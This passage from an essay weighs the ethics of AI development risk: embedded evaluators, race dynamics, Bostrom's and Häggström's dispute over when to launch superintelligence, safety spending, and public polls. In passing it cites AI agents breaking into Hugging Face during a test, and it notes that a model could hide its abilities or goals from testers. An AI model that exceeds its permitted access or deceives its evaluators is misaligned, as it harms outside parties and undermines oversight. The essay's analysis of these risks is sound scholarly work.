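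METR has since called for independent investigations with wider powers. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in one respect by committing to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

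Evaluators who are always present could object before a test resumes, whereas an investigator arrives after the damage. But they could also become too friendly with the staff they work beside, and a company that invited them can ask them to leave. They would protect outsiders much better if someone other than the company chose them and they could report a danger to a regulator without the company's permission.

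### If a rival will release it anyway

Developers can't excuse a badly contained test with the argument they often make, that holding back is pointless because a competitor will soon do the same thing. If another company's agents break into Hugging Face next month, they will add to the harm that OpenAI's agents did in July, not replace it.

The argument is stronger when the danger comes from releasing a model that criminals could misuse, because they may need only one such model. Suppose a release would cause outsiders an expected loss of 5 million, and there is an 80 percent chance that a rival would release an equally dangerous model on the same day. Holding back then prevents an expected loss of only 1 million, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the rival is six months behind, holding back also gives possible victims six months to improve their defences.

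The developer can't treat the 80 percent as fixed either, since the rival may be reasoning in the same way. If each of two companies releases its model because it expects the other to, both predictions come true, even if both companies would have preferred to wait. And a company that causes harm can't justify itself to the victim by saying that somebody else would have done it, since a hired killer could give the same excuse.

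Anthropic changed its policy in 2026 partly along these lines. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February omitted its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that if the more careful company stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead, and outsiders may end up in more danger.

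A company's promise to stop only if it has a significant lead would restrain it least in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Two level companies with this policy would both continue, however poor their safeguards were, because neither would have a significant lead. Each company also has an interest in judging that its lead is small. A promise to stop if named rivals stop too would address the fear of being overtaken and give the rivals a reason to agree. The companies would need a way to check on each other, which embedded evaluators could provide.

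Saeri and colleagues' experts ranked competition between developers among the five most severe risks, with an average 16.6 percent chance of a catastrophe in five years. When they assumed that companies and governments took practical measures against the risks, competition was no longer among the risks above 10 percent, so in their opinion people can slow the race.

OpenAI wrote after the break-in that other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, would soon have similar abilities. It still paused part of its training to improve security, and reported "significant cost and delays" to its research. One case can't show that restraint is practical in general, but OpenAI evidently thought the pause was worthwhile despite its rivals' progress.

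### What users lose by waiting

Delay also hurts people who would have used the new model, so the calculation has to include them. In the invented example, isolating the test leaves a net benefit of 30,000. Suppose isolation also delays the release by one day, and each user would have gained 0.10 that day by having the new model instead of the old one. With more than 300,000 users, their combined loss would exceed 30,000, and the precaution would no longer be worthwhile on the plain test. With a disproportion factor of 3 for the outsiders, that threshold would rise to 1.3 million users.

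Popular AI systems have many more users than that, so a developer could use this reasoning to refuse almost any precaution that causes delay. The developer should usually look for a precaution that doesn't cause delay, such as building an isolated environment before the model is ready or running a monitor during a test. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no customer was waiting for it.

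Some delays do more than inconvenience users. A model that helps doctors diagnose an illness, like a good drug, might save lives if it were available during the months a regulator spends checking it. In that case, people who have no say could die from either delay or release. But the loss from delay is only what the new model would have added to existing ones during that time, which may be small if those are already good. A faulty release may also hurt users, and Saeri and colleagues' experts counted them among the people most exposed. A developer that cites its users' losses as a reason to release sooner should publish its estimate of them beside its estimate of the harm to outsiders, because it profits if the first figure is high and the second is low.

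## Apply the method to the decision to build superintelligence

Waiting for a better chatbot usually does people little harm, but some writers think waiting for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, would lead to millions of avoidable deaths a year. Others think building it could kill everyone. Everyone alive would bear the risk and might benefit, but the heads of a few companies, and the governments that could stop them, would decide whether to build it.

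The people making this decision would die along with everyone else, but that may not give them enough reason to be careful, because an executive's own life is only one in 8 billion. Suppose a launch has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and we value each life at $10 million. The expected loss to the world is $800 trillion, of which the executive bears $100,000. Even if he values his own life a thousand times as highly, his expected loss is $100 million, and his stake in a successful company could be worth more.

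### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver. A family of three is in the back seat when a bridge ahead starts to open for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes. Any sensible family would refuse, because the jump carries a 1 percent chance of killing all four people in the car.

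Häggström wrote this shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, and he compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release it. He sees three differences. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from an AI model, the possible benefit and loss are both vastly larger, and the driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. This is least clear for the larger stakes, because a large enough benefit might justify a risk that saving five minutes can't.

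Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he thinks their present tests can't show it. No set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model could hide its abilities from the testers. Testers also have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so the test itself could cause harm. The break-in at Hugging Face a year later, which happened during a test, strongly supports this last point.

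He finds a precedent in the first nuclear explosion. Some physicists on the American bomb project had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but still called for further work in their report. The project went ahead in July 1945. In 2023, OpenAI judged in its report on GPT-4 that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources. It also called for further research, but released the model anyway.

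### The Faust parameter

No one can demand zero risk, since even crossing a street could conceivably lead to a world war. Häggström wouldn't object to a model with a 1 in 10^30 chance of ending civilisation. A 1 in a million chance is harder to accept, because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, since multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to absurd conclusions.

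In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the greatest chance of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

The 2 percent was the risk Aaronson would accept, though some readers took it as his estimate of the danger. He explained this in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at least as high. Häggström describes the Faust parameter as the extinction risk below which Aaronson would let AI development continue. That differs slightly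 from Aaronson's question, because someone might accept more risk for a cure for cancer than for a theory of quantum gravity.

A 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and it is 200 times HSE's upper limit on the yearly risk to members of the public. Aaronson may accept such a risk for himself, but that doesn't settle whether anyone may impose it on people who would accept only a smaller one.

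Häggström adds that a risk limit for one release is a poor guide to the risk of a whole series. If each new model carries an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 35 releases is 1 − 0.98^35, or about 51 percent. To keep the total at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. The total would be lower if the risks had a common cause, such as a flaw in a training method that all the companies use.

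The world has survived GPT-5 and several stronger models, but this is weak evidence that such releases are safe. If each release carried a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, there would still be an 82 percent chance of getting through ten without one.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today could gain from launching superintelligence even at a high risk of extinction. He doesn't address Häggström's paper, but he rejects comparisons like its taxi example, in which the family will be perfectly safe if the driver waits. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and leaving untreated a condition that will kill her.

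About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on building it, and argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it would kill everyone. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die of disease, ageing or other causes if nobody builds it.

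His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, they would live another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Let x be the chance that a launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

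which is true if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The limit on x depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 left instead of 40, and x would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

An extra year may also matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. A person who thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40 should accept at most a 50 percent risk of death to get them. Bostrom allows for this in a later version of the model, but he assumes only mild caution. Someone with that level of caution would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double her remaining years, and it's hard to believe many people would.

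### How long to wait

A choice between building superintelligence now and never building it leaves out the most obvious precaution, which is to wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait. Waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, but each year some people die who would have lived to benefit. It is better to keep waiting until the yearly fall in risk no longer outweighs this loss.

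Suppose a launch today has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. In the first year it falls by 5 percentage points. With 40 years left on average, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, and only half of them would have survived a launch, so waiting costs about 1.25 points. After nine years or so the risk has fallen to 19 percent, and the yearly gain and loss are equal. These are the results of his model with different assumptions, all for a starting risk of 50 percent:

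| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 10 percent a year | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| Same, but people discount the future at 3 percent a year | 11.3 years | 15 percent |
| Same discounting, and life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25 percent |
| Risk falls by 50 percent a year, no discounting | 3.9 years | 3 percent |
| Risk falls by 1 percent a year, no discounting | None | 50 percent |

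Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the extra years lie far in the future, while the danger comes at the launch. A better quality of life shortens it, because people then lose more by waiting for the good years to begin. Safety research can favour an early launch both when it is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves too little.

Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should decide the length of the pause as they go, launching sooner if the system keeps passing its safety tests and waiting longer if it fails them.

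But his model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. An annual death rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, over three times the 62 million that his own daily figure implies. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With the current death rate of about 0.8 percent, the best delay in the first row of the table would be nearly 20 years. That is somewhat too long because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. The right answer therefore lies between 9 and 20 years.

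Bostrom also gives little attention to other ways of living longer. He accepts that if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing sharply, it might be best to wait 50 years for much safer AI. He later told readers that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. But he doesn't estimate how likely that progress is, even though his case for haste depends on it.

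### Who consents to the operation?

A heart patient hears the odds and can refuse the operation, but in Bostrom's comparison everyone is a patient at the same time, and the surgeon doesn't have to ask any of them. We would condemn a surgeon who operated on someone who had refused, even if he had correctly calculated that the operation would increase her life expectancy.

Häggström's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!*, a direct answer to Bostrom, is that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent at all. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, for the same reason that one resident can't have a veto over a chlorine store. But he thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In his earlier paper, he called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it.

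A defender of Bostrom could use Frick's argument for giving children the riskier vaccine. If launching superintelligence improves each person's prospects, a decision-maker could justify the launch to each of them without adding up gains and losses across people.

That argument works only if the launch is a good bet for each person, and people's situations differ much more than those of Frick's children. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with 10 years left gains on average if the risk of extinction is below 67 percent, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, the launch would be a good bet only for the 80-year-old, but nobody could launch superintelligence for that person alone. Bostrom recognises this conflict and says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier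 launch, and that giving them priority would favour launching earlier.

People also differ in how they feel about gambling with their lives. Buchak's rule is to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Applied to 8 billion strangers, it would favour a much longer delay than Bostrom's tables do. Very cautious people can also fear dying before the cure arrives, but they already live with that danger, and a developer would be adding a new one.

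### Killing 97 percent of people for certain

Bostrom explains in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader illustrated the implication with a launch that is certain to kill a random 97 percent of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is above the present 40, so under the simple model, launching is the better choice. Almost anyone would call this launch mass murder, but under the model the case for it is exactly as strong as the case for a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everybody.

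Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models take more into account. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

The distinction between killing and allowing progress may help justify a government's decision not to ban superintelligence, but it doesn't help justify a company's decision to build it. Like the firm that fills a chlorine tank, the company starts the sequence that ends in people's deaths. The appeal to equality isn't very persuasive either, since it implies that everyone dying would be better in one respect than 240 million people surviving.

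Those survivors could also have children and rebuild. Bostrom's model gives this no weight because he deliberately considers only people who already exist. His earlier work included future people, and Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that 10^16 people could still live on this planet. If they counted equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth more than all the lives now on Earth, and a very long delay would be justified. Häggström thinks such calculations are unnecessary when the people in danger include everyone we know.

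Existing people also care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom notes that grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an early launch for their parents' sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and extinction would defeat that wish whatever their age. Häggström suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to tell them that they really want the gamble.

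Bostrom says the view he examined isn't the one he would endorse all things considered, but he thinks it could be part of a more complex view and is worth studying separately. He also points out that governments give little weight to people in the distant future, and even to living people in other countries. He says his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

These are fair limits for a theoretical paper, but it still concludes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. Surgery risks only the patient's life, and people would judge it very differently if it might also kill her family and everyone else.

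### What to spend on making it safer

Most of the dispute is about when to launch. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones addresses a question much closer to whether the chlorine firm should buy a valve. He starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American policymakers use. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, this could justify spending about 5 percent of national income a year, depending on how well the spending works.

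In the working-paper version, Jones (2025) compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of a year's income in lost economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

In most of the cases Jones considered, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year was justified even if future generations were given no weight. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) puts this at over $310 billion a year and says the best level of spending was above 20 percent of national income in some of his scenarios.

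The threshold probability helps show the assumption behind the lower figure. Spending $310 billion a year for 20 years would cost each of about 340 million Americans roughly $18,000. At $10 million per life, the spending would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of death by about 0.18 percentage points. Nobody knows whether more money for safety research would achieve that, since ideas and skilled people may be scarcer than funds. But this calculation includes only American lives, and success would also protect everyone else.

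People on either side of the timing debate can support this spending. If better-funded research cut the risk by half each year instead of by a tenth, the best delay in Bostrom's model would fall from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch from 19 percent to 3 percent, assuming a starting risk of 50 percent. Häggström's demand for consent would still apply, but people could reasonably agree to a 3 percent risk more readily than to a 19 percent one.

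### What the public has said

Recent American polls give little sign that the public has agreed to the present pace. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults surveyed by The Associated Press-NORC Center said AI is developing "too fast", while 27 percent said the speed was "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. AP-NORC's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), reports that eight in ten adults think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control.

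CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll of 2,051 US adults, taken from 16 to 18 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they hope for medical advances. These views are compatible with the kind of pause Bostrom recommends before deployment, but perhaps not with his wish to move quickly until then.

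In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI than people over 60. Bostrom's model would predict this, since the young have more years to lose and risk less by waiting. But the question was about AI in general and didn't mention extinction or longer lives, so younger people may have been thinking about jobs.

Neither result shows what risk of extinction people would accept. In a useful survey, respondents would learn about both the danger and the possible cures, then choose between launching now and waiting for a lower risk. Even then, a survey of Americans would represent only about 4 percent of the world's population, and respondents would not be authorising a decision by answering it.

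### Facts and consent

Häggström and Bostrom disagree on fewer points than their tone suggests. Häggström accepts that a superintelligence with the right goals could probably extend life enormously, and Bostrom accepts that launching one could kill everyone.

| Question | Häggström | Bostrom | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is extinction? | Well above 10 percent on the present course | Considers starting risks from 1 to 99 percent | Evidence about AI systems |
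| Would a pause help? | Yes, backed by regulation and treaties | A short, late one might, but a bad one could do harm | Evidence about research and politics |
| Do future people count? | Yes, though the case for caution doesn't need them | Leaves them for later work | Moral argument |
| Who may accept the risk for everyone? | A solid majority of the world's people | Doesn't say | A view about consent |

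Much of the factual disagreement about extinction concerns what goals a superintelligence would have. Häggström follows the common argument that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and would seek power and resources whatever its goal was. Aaronson admits that an intelligent system could have terrible goals, but thinks this is less likely than the argument implies. He thinks learning tends to improve people's goals as well as their abilities, and might do the same for machines. Experiments on how AI systems behave as they become more capable should help resolve this, although a system that hides its goals could mislead the researchers.

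The effects of a pause are also partly a factual matter. Bostrom fears that a pause could move the work to secret military projects or less careful countries, or that computing power could build up in the meantime and make progress dangerously sudden when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leaders are now only months apart, so such a pause would be short.

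Even if Bostrom and Häggström agreed on all these facts, they would still disagree. Suppose both believed that a launch today had a 15 percent chance of killing everyone, and that research would cut this risk by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 19 percent, so launching at once would be best. Häggström would call the same launch impermissible because almost nobody had agreed to it. He would want democratic consent even if there were no danger of extinction, since superintelligence would transform everyone's work and society.

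Bostrom could reply that people who die during a delay haven't consented to that either. The point is serious, especially if a government forbids a company to develop something that would save them. But stopping a rescuer is different when the rescue endangers other people. In Kamm's example, a driver can get five people to hospital in time only by running over a sixth. The driver has to stop, and the five can't complain that nobody asked them. The comparison isn't exact, because everyone on Earth is both a possible victim and a possible patient, which is a good reason to ask them which risk they prefer.

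A vote might favour Bostrom. If a well-informed majority of the world chose to launch superintelligence at a 5 percent risk, the decision would meet Häggström's own standard, but billions of people who had voted no would still face the danger. Children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't vote, and many of the patients with the most to gain would die before anyone could organise the vote.
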